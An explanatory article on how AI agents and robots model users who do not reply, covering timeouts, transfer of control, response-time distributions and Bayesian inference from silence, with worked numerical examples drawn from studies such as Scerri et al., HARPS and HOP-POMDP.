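# When the human does not reply: how agents model unresponsive users and decide whether to wait, act or hand over control

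## When an agent asks and nobody answers

Software agents and robots that work for a person sometimes need that person to make a decision. Since the late 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction have studied whether an agent that asks and gets no answer should keep waiting, decide for itself, or pass the decision to someone else.

Suppose an agent is halfway through compiling a quarterly revenue report for a manager when it finds that the billing database and the sales team's spreadsheet disagree on the same figures. Nothing in its instructions settles which source to use, so it messages the manager to ask. An hour passes without a reply. The report is due the next day, and most of the remaining charts depend on the choice. Current agents do get into this position. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows a coding agent that has paused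 work on a daily sales report until its user says which time zone defines a business day.

The agent's only evidence is its record of the message it sent. Non-response means that no usable answer has reached the agent by a given time, for whatever reason.

### The causes of silence

The manager's silence could have several causes. The message may never have arrived, or she may not have read it yet. She may have read it and be checking with the finance department, have put off replying until after lunch, or have decided not to reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) points out that an agent that sends its request by e-mail may be unable to tell even whether the user has read it.

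The agent's best response depends on why the manager hasn't replied. If the message got lost, waiting is useless, and a second message through another channel solves the problem. If she is already looking up the answer, a second message will only annoy her. If she has chosen not to reply, waiting longer won't help, and whether the agent may go ahead depends on her reason.

The most detailed evidence on how these causes get confused comes from people writing to each other. Cramton (2001) followed thirteen student teams whose members lived in different places and worked together mostly by e-mail and online chat. Silence in those teams meant, at various times, agreement, strong disagreement, indifference, absence, technical trouble or busyness. Some silent members had not noticed the question or had not realised that anyone wanted an answer.

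In one of her cases, a teammate was silent twice, for different reasons. Paul believed he had sent six e-mails to his whole team, but his mailing list left out a teammate, Don. When Don proposed a chat room without mentioning the one Paul had spent hours finding, Paul took it as resentment. He then wrote to Don to check the address. Don didn't answer, quite possibly because Paul seemed to him to have contributed nothing so far. Paul eventually corrected the list but still believed that Don had deliberately ignored his work.

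Other teams took silence for consent. The American members of one team read their Portuguese partners' silence after an electronic vote as agreement. When the Americans asked, the Portuguese members replied that the others had already decided everything and that they themselves knew nothing about the chosen business idea. In another team, a member asked whether she needed to submit anything before going away, heard nothing, and assumed everything was fine. Her teammates' terse requests arrived after she had left.

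Cramton's material is a set of case histories, so it gives no frequencies that an agent could use as probabilities. In these cases, some people who knew little about their distant partners' circumstances guessed the cause of a silence wrongly and kept believing the guess after the facts had come out. A software agent may have one advantage over them, since some channels report that a message was delivered or seen. Such a report rules out a lost message, but the agent still can't tell whether a manager is thinking about the question or has moved on to something else.

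Some designs do not distinguish between the causes of silence. In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe remotely driven robots that ask their operator questions, such as whether a moving shape in a camera image is an intruder. Each question has an expiry time, and a failure to respond, "whether intentional or not", can lead the robot to raise its own level of autonomy. This simplification is reasonable where every cause of silence calls for the same reaction, but it would be a bad rule for an agent whose operator had kept quiet because she objected.

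### Late answers and wrong answers

A request can also fail because the answer comes late. Until it arrives, a late answer counts as non-response, and the agent may already have acted by then. The damage depends on how reversible that action was. If the agent chose the spreadsheet at four and the manager writes "use the billing database" at six in the evening, the agent can still rebuild the charts, but the answer is useless if the agent has already sent the report to the board.

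The human may also give a wrong answer, and waiting does not protect the agent against that. Suppose the manager replies within a minute and names the spreadsheet, but has forgotten that the sales team stopped updating it in March. The report will be wrong even though the agent got a prompt answer. Fong and colleagues found in a user study that different people may answer the same robot's question quite differently, so at least some of those answers could not have been the best ones. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) distinguishes between people responding late, taking an incorrect action, and failing to take over when a system asks them to.

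Many models include only part of this. Wang and colleagues assume that every human answer is correct so that they can study timing alone. This simplification is harmless as long as nobody applies the resulting policies to people who answer promptly but incorrectly.

### Who holds the decision

In adjustable autonomy, control of a decision can pass between the agent and the human while the task runs. Each change is called a transfer of control. In the example, the agent's message transfers the choice of data source to the manager. If the agent later stops waiting and picks a source itself, it transfers control back to itself.

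Scerri and colleagues model a transfer of control using a few quantities. Decision quality is the expected value of a given party's decision, before subtracting any loss from waiting. It depends on how likely that party is to choose well and how much harm a mistake would do, so a party that rarely errs can still have low decision quality if its mistakes are severe. Wait cost is the loss that builds up until the decision is made. In their model it never falls over time, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. The model also includes the probability that the person will have responded by any given time, and the agent's option to postpone the deadline at a penalty, as when it asks the board to accept the report a day later.

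The timeout is the moment the agent stops waiting, and the fallback is what it does next. It can act on its own judgement, stop, ask someone else, or put the task into a condition where further delay does little harm. Zilberstein gives that last option a precise meaning. A system is in a live state until it reaches a dead end, where it can no longer achieve its goal even with human help. The Mars rover Curiosity has a safe mode of this kind, which it enters when it detects certain irregularities. It then keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with the control centre and waits for engineers to work out a new plan. The report agent's equivalent would be to save both versions of the figures and send nothing to the board.

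Zilberstein calls a system strong if it plans for human intervention and always stays in a safe state. His definition assumes that people eventually act, however late, so it does not cover a manager who has left the company and will never reply.

### Why two simple rules fail

The simplest policies give the decision to either the human or the agent and never reassign it. Under "ask and wait", the agent leaves the decision with the human even if no reply comes, while under "act alone" it never asks. We can compare these policies by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

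Here are some invented numbers for the report. A report built on the right source is worth 100 points and one built on the wrong source is worth nothing. The agent picks the right source 60% of the time and the manager 95% of the time. The agent loses 2 points for every hour it waits. There is a 75% chance that the manager replies after exactly three hours and a 25% chance that she never replies. The report is due in 24 hours, and if no one has chosen a source by then, it is worth nothing and the agent has lost 48 points by waiting. In a third plan, the agent asks, waits up to five hours, and chooses the source itself if the manager hasn't replied.

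| Plan | Value if she replies (75%) | Value if she never replies (25%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask and wait | 89 | −48 | 54.75 |
| Ask, wait five hours, then act alone | 89 | 50 | 79.25 |

An agent that acts alone wastes the manager's better knowledge. Her choice is worth 35 points more than the agent's, and three hours of waiting would have lost only 6. An agent that asks and waits can use her knowledge if she replies, but it keeps waiting if she doesn't, and without a deadline it would wait forever. On these numbers, asking and waiting is worse than never asking once the chance that she never replies exceeds about 21%.

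The third plan scores highest because it lets the agent take the decision back, but the ranking depends on the inputs. If the agent chose correctly 90% of the time, acting at once would be worth 90 points and asking with a five-hour timeout would be worth 86.75, so the agent would do better not to ask. Scerri and colleagues also conclude that no single strategy is best in every setting, and that handing over control once and waiting is sometimes optimal.

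Fong and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for a robot that can't tell whether something is blocking its path. Waiting for the path to clear may delay it indefinitely, a detour may use too many resources, and driving on may wreck it. A person could often tell from the camera image whether the path is blocked, but this helps the robot only if someone is looking.

The calculation above used fixed assumptions for three things an agent would have to work out: whether and when a reply will come, what the lack of a reply so far means, and what to do in the meantime. The 75% and the three hours answer the first question. The table leaves out the second because the manager's silence gave the agent no information about which source was right or whether she had seen the message. The five-hour timeout answers the third, but nobody tried to optimise it.

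Two standard models let an agent handle these questions step by step. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards or penalties. For the report, a state could record the hour and whether the manager has answered. The action "wait" then leads to a state one hour later, with or without an answer, and loses 2 points either way. Solving the MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives the best action in each state, taking later steps into account. The agent can therefore compare deciding now with waiting until noon and deciding then. Scerri and colleagues build their model this way, with "wait" as an explicit action.

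An MDP assumes that the agent can observe the state, but the agent often can't observe whether the manager has read the message. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, allows for that. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state (unread, read and pending, ignored) and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, including another hour without a reply. A POMDP is harder to solve than an MDP, but it is worth using when the reason for the silence would change what the agent does, for example when the agent can resend the message.

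### Where the problem was first studied

One origin of this research is work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can start an action. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented a calendar assistant called LookOut, which read the e-mail the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut compared this probability with two thresholds derived from expected utility. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked the user between the two, and opened the calendar or drafted the appointment above the upper one.

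LookOut also had a timeout. If the user was too busy to respond, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted the service. Scerri and colleagues later wrote that LookOut does not address missing or late responses. That is too strong as a description of the program, but it is fair to Horvitz's formula for the value of asking, which has no term for an unanswered question. LookOut could do without that term because its fallback was to do nothing, and the user could always open the calendar by hand.

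That excuse no longer holds once other people depend on the decision. Scerri and colleagues developed their model for the Electric Elves, office assistants whose silence could leave colleagues waiting for a meeting to start. The model included both the response probability and the wait cost, and let control pass back and forth as often as the situation required. They observed that much of the earlier work on adjustable autonomy had assumed that anyone asked for a decision would make it promptly.

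In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a survey written for a report by the autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS) research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write that agents built on language models must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow responses and actions already underway. They want the older models of control transfer to govern these agents, extended to cover uncertain tool outcomes, reversibility, permissions and human availability. They also warn against relying on more questions, because repeated approval requests can burden users, and passing a decision up to a person does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

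## Predicting whether and when a reply will come

In the revenue-report example, the manager replied after exactly three hours or not at all. An agent that works with real people needs a response-time distribution instead, which gives the probability that a reply arrives by each moment after the request and the probability that it never arrives.

### From a fixed chance to a constant reply rate

The simplest model divides time into periods. In each one, the person can receive and answer a request with the same probability a, called her availability, whatever happened in earlier periods. Wang and colleagues use it as a rough description of someone who checks on her agents now and then between other duties. If only one question is waiting, the probability of no answer after k periods is (1 − a)^k, and the average wait is 1/a periods. With hourly periods and a = 0.25, the average wait is four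 hours, and there is a 32% chance that she still hasn't answered by then.

As the periods get shorter and the chance of a reply in each shrinks in proportion, the model approaches the exponential model. Its only parameter is the reply rate ρ, the chance per unit of time that a reply arrives, given that none has arrived yet. The probability that the person hasn't replied by time t is S(t) = e^(−ρt), and the average reply time is 1/ρ.

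Scerri and colleagues used this model to analyse their office assistants. On average, their users took five minutes to answer a dialog box on a workstation, an hour to answer a message on a Palm handheld computer, and about two days to decide whether to present at a research meeting. With those averages, the model gives an 86% chance of an answer within ten minutes at the workstation, 15% on the Palm and 0.3% for the decision about presenting.

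If the reply rate ρ is constant, the time an agent has already waited does not change how much longer it should expect to wait. After a silence of length s, the probability of a further silence of length t is e^(−ρ(s+t)) / e^(−ρs) = e^(−ρt). For a user who takes five minutes to reply on average, the model predicts an average of five more minutes even after an hour of silence. This simplifies planning because the agent can predict the reply without tracking how long it has waited. But the prediction is hard to believe for someone who normally answers from her desk, since an hour of silence suggests she has left it.

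Step-by-step planning requires the probability of a reply in the next interval given that none has come so far. This equals the probability that the reply falls in that interval divided by the probability that the person hasn't replied before it starts. Scerri and colleagues' table of transition probabilities gives only the numerator, which may be shorthand. If replies take five minutes on average, 8.6% of all replies arrive between the tenth and fifteenth minute, but a person who has been silent for ten minutes has a 63% chance of replying in the next five.

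### Requests that will never get an answer

Some requests never get an answer, however long the agent waits. Let n be their share, and let S(t) now be the chance that a person who will answer has not yet done so. Then

P(no reply by t) = n + (1 − n)S(t).

The agent can't tell in advance whether a request will get a reply, but it can update its estimate as the silence continues. Let n be the probability that a request never gets a reply, and S(t) the probability that a reply takes longer than t if one does come. By Bayes' rule, the probability that no reply will ever come, given silence up to t, is n / (n + (1 − n)S(t)). As t grows, S(t) falls toward 0 and this probability approaches 1.

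Suppose that 20% of requests never get an answer and that the other replies follow the exponential model with a mean of five minutes.

| Minutes of silence | Chance of a silence this long | Chance that no reply will ever come | Reply rate per minute | Chance of a reply in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.160 | 51% |
| 5 | 49% | 40% | 0.119 | 38% |
| 10 | 31% | 65% | 0.070 | 22% |
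| 15 | 24% | 83% | 0.033 | 10% |

The reply rate here is 0.2 per minute, the rate for someone who will answer, multiplied by the probability that the request will get an answer. It falls to about a fifth of its starting value in fifteen minutes because the agent becomes more confident that the manager won't reply. If she is going to reply, her reply is still five minutes away on average.

In this model some replies never come, so the average wait is infinite. An "average reply time" of five minutes counts only the replies that came, so an agent should plan using the probability of a reply by a given time instead.

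The reply rate can also fall even when every user eventually replies. Suppose a user takes five minutes to reply on average when she is at her workstation and an hour when she is out with her Palm. The agent doesn't know where she is and gives each possibility a 50% chance. After fifteen minutes of silence, the probability that she is at the workstation has dropped to 6%, and the reply rate has fallen by about three quarters. An agent would be wrong to take this fall as a sign that she will never answer.

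### How long people have taken

The largest set of measurements comes from e-mail. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users who exchanged 187 million messages over several months. The most common reply time was two minutes, half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% came within a day. The mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, because a small share of replies took an extremely long time.

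No exponential curve fits those figures, because the reply rate falls steeply over time. A curve with the right mean would have a median of about 800 minutes, and one with the right median would have fewer than one reply in a billion arrive after the first day. About a third of the replies came within 15 minutes, another third between 15 and 164 minutes, and the last third later. Of the replies still to come, roughly 2.7% arrived per minute in the first 15 minutes, 0.5% per minute over the next two and a half hours, and 0.1% per minute for the rest of the day. Requests that never get an answer can't explain this fall, because the figures cover only messages that got one. Differences between people explain some of it, since fast repliers soon answer and only slow ones remain.

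Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, found a similar pattern within a single person's e-mail. The reply times of the user he plotted followed a power law, in which the probability density of a reply time τ was roughly proportional to 1/τ. Under a 1/τ distribution, each tenfold range of times contains the same share of replies, so as many arrive between 10 and 100 minutes as between 100 and 1,000.

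His explanation is that people work through a list of tasks in order of priority. In his simulation, a person repeatedly does the highest-priority task on a list of fixed length and replaces it with a new task of random priority. High-priority tasks get done almost at once, while low-priority ones wait as long as higher-priority ones keep arriving. The waiting times then follow the 1/τ curve, even with a list of only two tasks. If the simulated person picks tasks at random, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution instead.

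Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral disputed both the power law and the mechanism in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005). They reanalysed the same records, which cover 3,188 people using a university's mail server over 83 days. For the 760 users who had replied to at least ten messages, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve, described the data better than a power law. They also pointed out that when Barabási's simulated person almost always picks the highest-priority task, 99.9% of tasks get done as soon as they arrive.

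Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* (2005), conceded that a log-normal may fit some users as well as a power law does, and argued that the records were too short to decide between them. The choice hardly matters to an agent that waits minutes or hours, because the reply rate falls under both curves after the first few minutes, but it matters more for silences of several days.

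Their answer to the objection about immediate replies is more useful. Suppose an e-mail arrives at nine, and its recipient first checks her mail at 11:56 and answers immediately. The sender has waited almost three hours, but the message spent less than a minute on the recipient's task list. When they measured response time from the first e-mail a user sent after a message arrived, as a sign that she was at her computer, they found a large group of immediate replies. Response time therefore has two parts, the time until the person sees the request and the time from then until she acts on it. If the channel shows that she has seen the message, an agent can drop the first part from its forecast.

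Data on people working with software agents are newer and harder to interpret. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, measured the gap before each further message from the user. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, a tenth of the gaps exceeded 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred exceeded 13.9 hours. A few very long gaps raised the mean to 46.7 minutes. Users often spend these gaps reading or testing the agent's output, so the figures are only a rough guide to how fast they answer a question. Waiting for the human took up 92.3% of total session time, mostly in sessions that people had left open for hours or days.

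Unlike most of these studies, *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) counts the requests that got no answer. The study's phone app, a chatbot that encouraged 83 people to walk more, opened each conversation with a greeting, never sent reminders, and recorded whether and when the user replied. Of the 1,091 greetings that the study classed as sent at random times, 28.4% got a reply within ten minutes and 65.6% got one eventually. The remaining 34.4% never got a reply, and they made up 48% of the greetings still unanswered after ten minutes.

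Those numbers match the formula for n, but the exponential part again does not fit. The replies took 90.5 minutes on average, and under an exponential curve with that mean, only about 7% of the greetings would have had a reply within ten minutes. An agent would do better to keep the share n and replace the exponential S(t) with a log-normal or a curve taken from its own records.

### Forecasting availability

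All the models so far count the minutes since the request, whatever the time of day. If an agent used the five-minute example for a request sent at 11 p.m., it would be 99% sure by 11:30 that no reply would ever come, even if the manager had just gone to bed. Kooti and colleagues found that e-mails received at night or at weekends got slower replies. The simplest correction is to count only the time when the person is likely to be available, which requires predicting her availability.

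*Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2002) describes two systems that made such forecasts at Microsoft. The earlier one, part of an e-mail program called Priorities, recorded keyboard and mouse use and nearby sound at one computer. To predict when an absent user would return, it looked up her past absences that had lasted at least as long as the current one, at a similar time of day and with a similar calendar. If it found too few, it widened the search. It then counted how many of these absences had ended by each later time. In one example, a user had just stepped out of her office in the afternoon, and the program gave a 90% probability that she would be back within six minutes.

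Coordinate, the later system, combined records from several devices and learned a Bayesian network, a model of how some facts make others more or less likely. For each meeting in the user's calendar, it forecast when she would return if she attended and when she would return if she didn't, then averaged the two forecasts, weighted by the probability that she would attend.

Horvitz and colleagues trained the meeting model on 559 appointments from one user's calendar and tested it on the next 100. It predicted attendance correctly 92% of the time. Always predicting attendance would have been right about 64% of the time, the share of all the appointments that the user attended. The model was 81% accurate at predicting whether a meeting allowed little, some or much interruption, compared with about 50% for always guessing the most common category. This evidence is limited because it comes from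 one person's calendar, and only the research team had used the system.

Later studies covered more people and predicted reactions to messages more directly. *NotiMind* (2017) summarises a 2006 study by Avrahami and Hudson of 90,000 instant messages among 16 colleagues at Microsoft. Their models predicted with 90.1% accuracy whether a message would get a response within a set time, ranging from 30 seconds to ten minutes. The strongest predictors included how much the person was using the computer and how long ago they had last sent a message. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, another study used data on phone use to predict with 80% accuracy whether people were attentive to messages. Its participants were attentive for about twelve hours a day, and their inattentive spells often lasted only two to five minutes.

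Much of this work predicts attention, which is easier to get than an answer. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) counts any visible reaction to a notification, including swiping it away, as attending to it. It cites a study that used data such as screen activity and the hour of day to predict whether someone would attend to a message within 6.15 minutes, the median time. The study's predictions of prompt attention were right 81.2% of the time, but an agent can't conclude that its question would have been answered that often.

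To estimate the chance of a reply, the agent has to combine the presence forecast with a response-time model. Suppose the manager has a 90% chance of being back within six minutes, answers 80% of requests, and takes five minutes on average to reply once she is back. If these are independent and her response times are exponentially distributed, the chance of a reply within eleven minutes is at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.63, or about 45%, so an agent that relied on the 90% forecast alone would be far too confident.

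A forecast can also help the agent choose when to ask. Mishra and colleagues built an app that sometimes delayed a greeting for up to half an hour, until a model predicted that the user was likely to reply within ten minutes. The model was trained on data from an earlier study and used the time and type of day, the phone's battery, lock and Wi-Fi status, and the user's physical activity. Users replied within ten minutes to 39% of the greetings timed by the model and 28% of those sent at random times. They eventually replied to 74% and 66%, respectively.

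The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. If the model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the greeting anyway and counted it as sent at a random time. The authors argue that half an hour after a random moment is still a random moment. But the model had just classified that whole half-hour as unsuitable, so if the model works at all, these greetings should have done worse than average and lowered the figure for random times.

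### Estimating the distribution from logs

An agent that records its requests soon has its own data on response times. These times are exact for answered requests, but an unanswered request shows only that the person had not replied by the time the agent stopped watching. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving these requests out makes people look more responsive than they are.

Suppose an agent has sent ten requests and watched each for 30 minutes. Six got replies, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 minutes, and four got none. If the agent drops the four unanswered requests, the average reply time is five minutes. An exponential model with that average gives an 86% chance of a reply within ten minutes, but only 60% of the ten requests got a reply in that time.

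To include the unanswered requests in the exponential model, the agent divides the number of replies by the total time it waited for all ten requests, which gives 6 replies in 30 + 120 minutes, or 0.04 per minute. The average reply time becomes 25 minutes and the chance of a reply within ten minutes drops to 33%, which is too low because a constant reply rate treats the four silent requests as very slow ones. A model in which 40% of requests never get a reply (n = 0.4) and the rest take five minutes on average gives 52%, the closest of the three to the log. The agent therefore has to account for both censoring and requests that never get an answer.

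The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the probability that a request is still unanswered after a given wait, without choosing a curve in advance. The agent starts at 100% and lowers the probability at each waiting time when a reply appears in the log. If five requests were still waiting at minute eight and one of them then got its reply, the agent multiplies the probability by 4/5. A request that the agent watched for only six minutes still counts among those waiting until minute six, then drops out.

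The method gives no information about what happens after the agent stops listening. If the agent always stops after ten minutes, people who answer after an hour look the same in its log as people who never answer. An agent that acts at its timeout should therefore keep recording late replies, even when it can no longer use them.

Estimates are also biased if the agent stops watching for a reason related to when the reply would come. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent withdraws its question when it finds the answer in old records. The success of that search doesn't depend on whether the human is available, so treating the withdrawn question as a censored observation doesn't bias the estimate. If the agent withdrew its questions whenever the human went into a meeting, it would remove the slow cases from its data and underestimate how long replies take.

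The published figures have similar omissions. Kooti and colleagues kept only pairs of users who had each sent the other at least five replies, which leaves out people who rarely answer. *TraceLab* measures the time until the user's next message, so it has no measurement for a user who never returns. Mishra and colleagues point out that earlier phone studies analysed only participants who had responded often enough. They kept all 83 of their own participants for most of the analysis, but one part covers only the 61 who had received greetings timed by every version of the software, which excludes many early dropouts. In that group, 74% of random-time greetings eventually got a reply, compared with 66% among all 83.

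### Where the models break

People's reply habits change. Over the three weeks of Mishra and colleagues' study, replies to greetings sent at random times became rarer, both within ten minutes and overall. An agent still using its first-week estimate of n in the third week would have expected too many replies. Recent data about the same person help most. Kooti and colleagues tried to predict whether an e-mail reply would fall into the fastest, middle or slowest third, using 83 facts about the two correspondents and the message. Seven of these facts, all about the pair's earlier reply times, were enough to pick the right third 58% of the time, nearly as often as all 83, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent should also expect its estimates to fail abruptly when the person changes jobs or goes on leave.

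Reminders change the distribution that the agent is trying to measure. If it always sends a reminder after ten minutes, its log will show extra replies soon afterwards, and it can learn little from them about what would happen without a reminder. The formula for n does not help, because it puts lost messages, which a reminder can rescue, in the same share as deliberate refusals. To learn the effect of reminders, the agent would have to send them in some cases and not in other, similar cases. Kooti and colleagues' data offer only a hint about this effect. When someone had written several times before getting a reply, they measured the reply time from the first message. Measuring from the last message made replies only slightly faster overall, but most of those follow-up messages may not have been reminders.

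The reply rate also depends on the request. Scerri and colleagues' users needed minutes for one kind of question and days for another. Among Kooti and colleagues' e-mail users, the median reply time was 56 minutes for messages with attachments and 32 minutes for those without. Longer messages also got slower replies, up to about 200 words. Barabási found no link between message size and reply time for the user he examined and concluded that priority mattered more. In the chatbot study, every conversation opened with a bare greeting, so the measured rates can't show how people react to a difficult question. If an agent pools quick yes-or-no questions with requests for a considered judgement, the resulting curve will predict replies too late for the first kind and too early for the second. The agent should keep separate estimates for different kinds of request and draw on the overall average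 while it has few examples of a kind.

Separate estimates don't solve the problem when the manager's delay depends on what she thinks of the particular proposal. If she approves routine purchases at once and puts off the ones she dislikes, her delay is also evidence about her answer.

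## Learning from silence and from unreliable answers

How much the manager's delay reveals about her answer depends on her habits. Suppose she approves of 90% of the agent's proposals, and after an hour she has still not answered 20% of those she approves of and 70% of those she dislikes. After an hour without a reply, the agent should lower its probability that she approves from 90% to 72%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07). With another person or another question, the same hour of silence could raise that probability or leave it unchanged. To work out which, the agent needs a model that treats the person as a source of information and "no answer" as a possible observation.

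### Silence that carries no information

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) builds such a model for a simulated drone that searches a square kilometre for a moving target. A remote operator watches the area through cameras and labels regions that she draws on a map. The drone can then ask her, for example, whether the target is north of the farm. It plans with a POMDP in which the target's position is the hidden state.

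The model represents the operator with two fixed probabilities, both given to the drone in advance. She answers a question with probability ξ (her availability), and an answer she gives is right with probability η (her accuracy). If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the drone receives "yes" with probability ξη, "no" with probability ξ(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − ξ.

Because ξ is the same wherever the target is, it cancels when the drone applies Bayes' rule to a silence:

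P(s | no answer) = (1 − ξ)P(s) / Σ(1 − ξ)P(s′) = P(s).

The silence does not change the drone's beliefs about the target. The operator's availability also cancels out of the calculation when she does answer. If the drone puts the chance that the target is north of the farm at 30% and the operator's accuracy is 90%, a "yes" raises that chance to 79%, whether she answers nine questions in ten or one in ten.

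The decision to ask still depends on the operator's availability, ξ. The drone loses one point for every question, answered or not, and gains 100 for catching the target. If an answer would raise its expected score by G points, a question is worth asking when ξG is more than 1. This means G must be above about 1.1 for an operator with an availability of 0.9, and above about 3.3 for one with an availability of 0.3. The drone can keep flying while it asks, so the model needs no penalty for waiting.

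In 250 simulated searches with an operator whose availability and accuracy were both 90%, the drone caught the target 82% of the time, compared with 63% without an operator. Burks and colleagues then varied the operator's true availability and the value the drone assumed (ξ). Higher true availability led to more captures, while the assumed value made little difference. Judging by the formulas, this may be because a wrong ξ can make the drone ask too often or too rarely but can't distort what it concludes from an answer or a silence.

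They also tested the system with 36 people, each of whom helped with three searches of up to 15 minutes. The drone caught the target in 78% of searches when participants could only answer its questions, 89% when they could only volunteer information, and 97% when they could do both. Without a human, it caught the target in 47.5% of 40 runs. Participants answered 57% of the questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing the drone's questions. How often participants answered had no clear relation to how fast the drone caught the target. More accurate participants got faster captures, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation.

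A single accuracy figure is also a crude summary of what people told the drone. One participant knowingly reported a false position to draw the drone away from a town it kept searching. The false report helped, but the model would treat it as an error.

The assumption of constant availability may be wrong for these operators too. If an operator tends to answer only when she can see the target on a camera, her silence is evidence that the target is out of view, and a drone that uses a constant ξ ignores that evidence.

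### Silence as evidence of where the robot is

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, gave every place its own availability. Their robot travels through an office building with imprecise sensors. When it is unsure of its position, it can ask whoever works at that spot to tell it where it is. They call the model a HOP-POMDP, for "human observation provider". If the person at place s answers with probability α_s, then

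P(s | no answer) = (1 − α_s)P(s) / Σ(1 − α_s′)P(s′).

The availabilities no longer cancel unless they are all equal, so a silence shifts the robot's beliefs towards places where people seldom answer.

Their test problem has two offices. The robot heads for one of them and arrives there 75% of the time, but otherwise ends up at the other without knowing it. The person in the first office answers 70% of the time and the person in the second 40%. If the robot headed for the first office and gets no answer, its probability of being there falls from 75% to 60%. If it headed for the second, silence raises its probability of being there from 75% to 86%. A place where nobody works has an availability of zero, so silence favours it most.

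A robot can average out the errors of a noisy sensor by reading it again, but Rosenthal and colleagues point out that asking the same person again won't produce a different observation. If she is out of her office, she will still be out a few seconds later. A robot that treated a second silence as new evidence would wrongly lower its estimate from 60% to 43%. Their robot instead takes the best action that doesn't involve asking.

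The HOP-POMDP penalizes a question only if the person answers, on the assumption that an unanswered request hasn't bothered her. The robot can therefore try people who rarely respond without incurring a penalty when they don't answer. The assumption is reasonable if the office is empty, but less so if the person lost her train of thought and then decided to ignore the robot. It also means there is no penalty for the time the robot spends waiting at the door when nobody answers.

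Rosenthal and colleagues also applied the model to a part of their own building with 37 offices, using availability figures from an earlier study of its occupants. The robot planned a longer route instead of the shortest one because more people along the longer route were likely to answer. They conclude that such routes lead to more successful trips, but they compare only the planned routes and report no success rates.

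### Learning availability on the job

A newly installed robot doesn't know who answers. The paper's learning algorithm, LM-HOP, starts from a guess for each person and updates it after every question. The difficulty is that the robot asks when it is unsure where it is, so it can't be sure whose silence it has just observed. It therefore spreads each result over all the places where it might be. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to being at s, and let t count its runs so far. The new estimates are

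after an answer: α̂_s ← (1 − b(s)/t) α̂_s + b(s)/t

after a silence: α̂_s ← (1 − b(s)/t) α̂_s.

Each estimate is a running average that gives more weight to a result at places where the robot probably was. The algorithm learns accuracy the same way, by raising the estimate for the person at the place named in the answer and lowering the others.

Solving the POMDP again after every question would take too long, so the robot does it only when a chi-squared test shows that a person's record of answering no longer fits the current estimate. If the robot estimates that someone answers 70% of questions, for instance, it makes a new plan when the actual share is so far from 70% that chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

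Rosenthal and colleagues warn that the estimates may never reach the true values, because some missed replies are attributed to people who always answer. In an extreme case, one person always answers, the other never does, and the robot is always 75% sure that it is with the first. If the first person is there 75% of the time and the robot doesn't revise its belief about who is there after the response, it gets answers 75% of the time and its estimates for both people drift towards 75%.

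In the two-office problem, with people who always answered correctly, the algorithm's estimates rose from zero to 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs, close to the true values of 70% and 40%. The algorithm solved the POMDP 20 to 30 times during those runs, compared with a thousand to a million times for earlier learning methods on problems of similar size.

Rosenthal and colleagues also claim that LM-HOP earns more reward than either pure exploration or always following the current best plan, but their own figures contradict the second comparison. LM-HOP averaged 3.0 points, compared with −0.2 for pure exploration, 4.7 for always following the current plan, and 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values. They still prefer LM-HOP because the robot that always followed its plan did very badly when it happened to choose the path with lower availability first. The algorithm's printed schedule may partly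 explain LM-HOP's lower score. It makes random actions more common as the runs go on, whereas such algorithms normally explore less over time, though this may only be a misprint.

### "I will send this unless you object"

Whether a user stays silent can also depend on what her answer would be. Suppose the agent sends the manager a draft letter with the notice "I will send this unless you object". Before sending the notice, the agent estimates a 90% chance that she approves of the letter. If she reads the notice, the chance that she says nothing is 60% if she approves and only 10% if she objects. These numbers are invented.

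If she has definitely read the notice, the probability that she approves, given her silence, is 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 98%. If she may not have read it, silence is weaker evidence, because someone who hasn't seen a notice is silent whether or not she would have approved.

| Chance that she read the notice | Chance of silence if she approves | Chance of silence if she objects | Approval after silence |
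|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 93% |
| 90% | 64% | 19% | 97% |
| 100% | 60% | 10% | 98% |

The silence is also evidence about whether she read the notice. In the second row, it lowers the probability that she did from 50% to 35%. A read receipt would therefore help this agent a good deal by raising the probability of approval from 93% to 98%.

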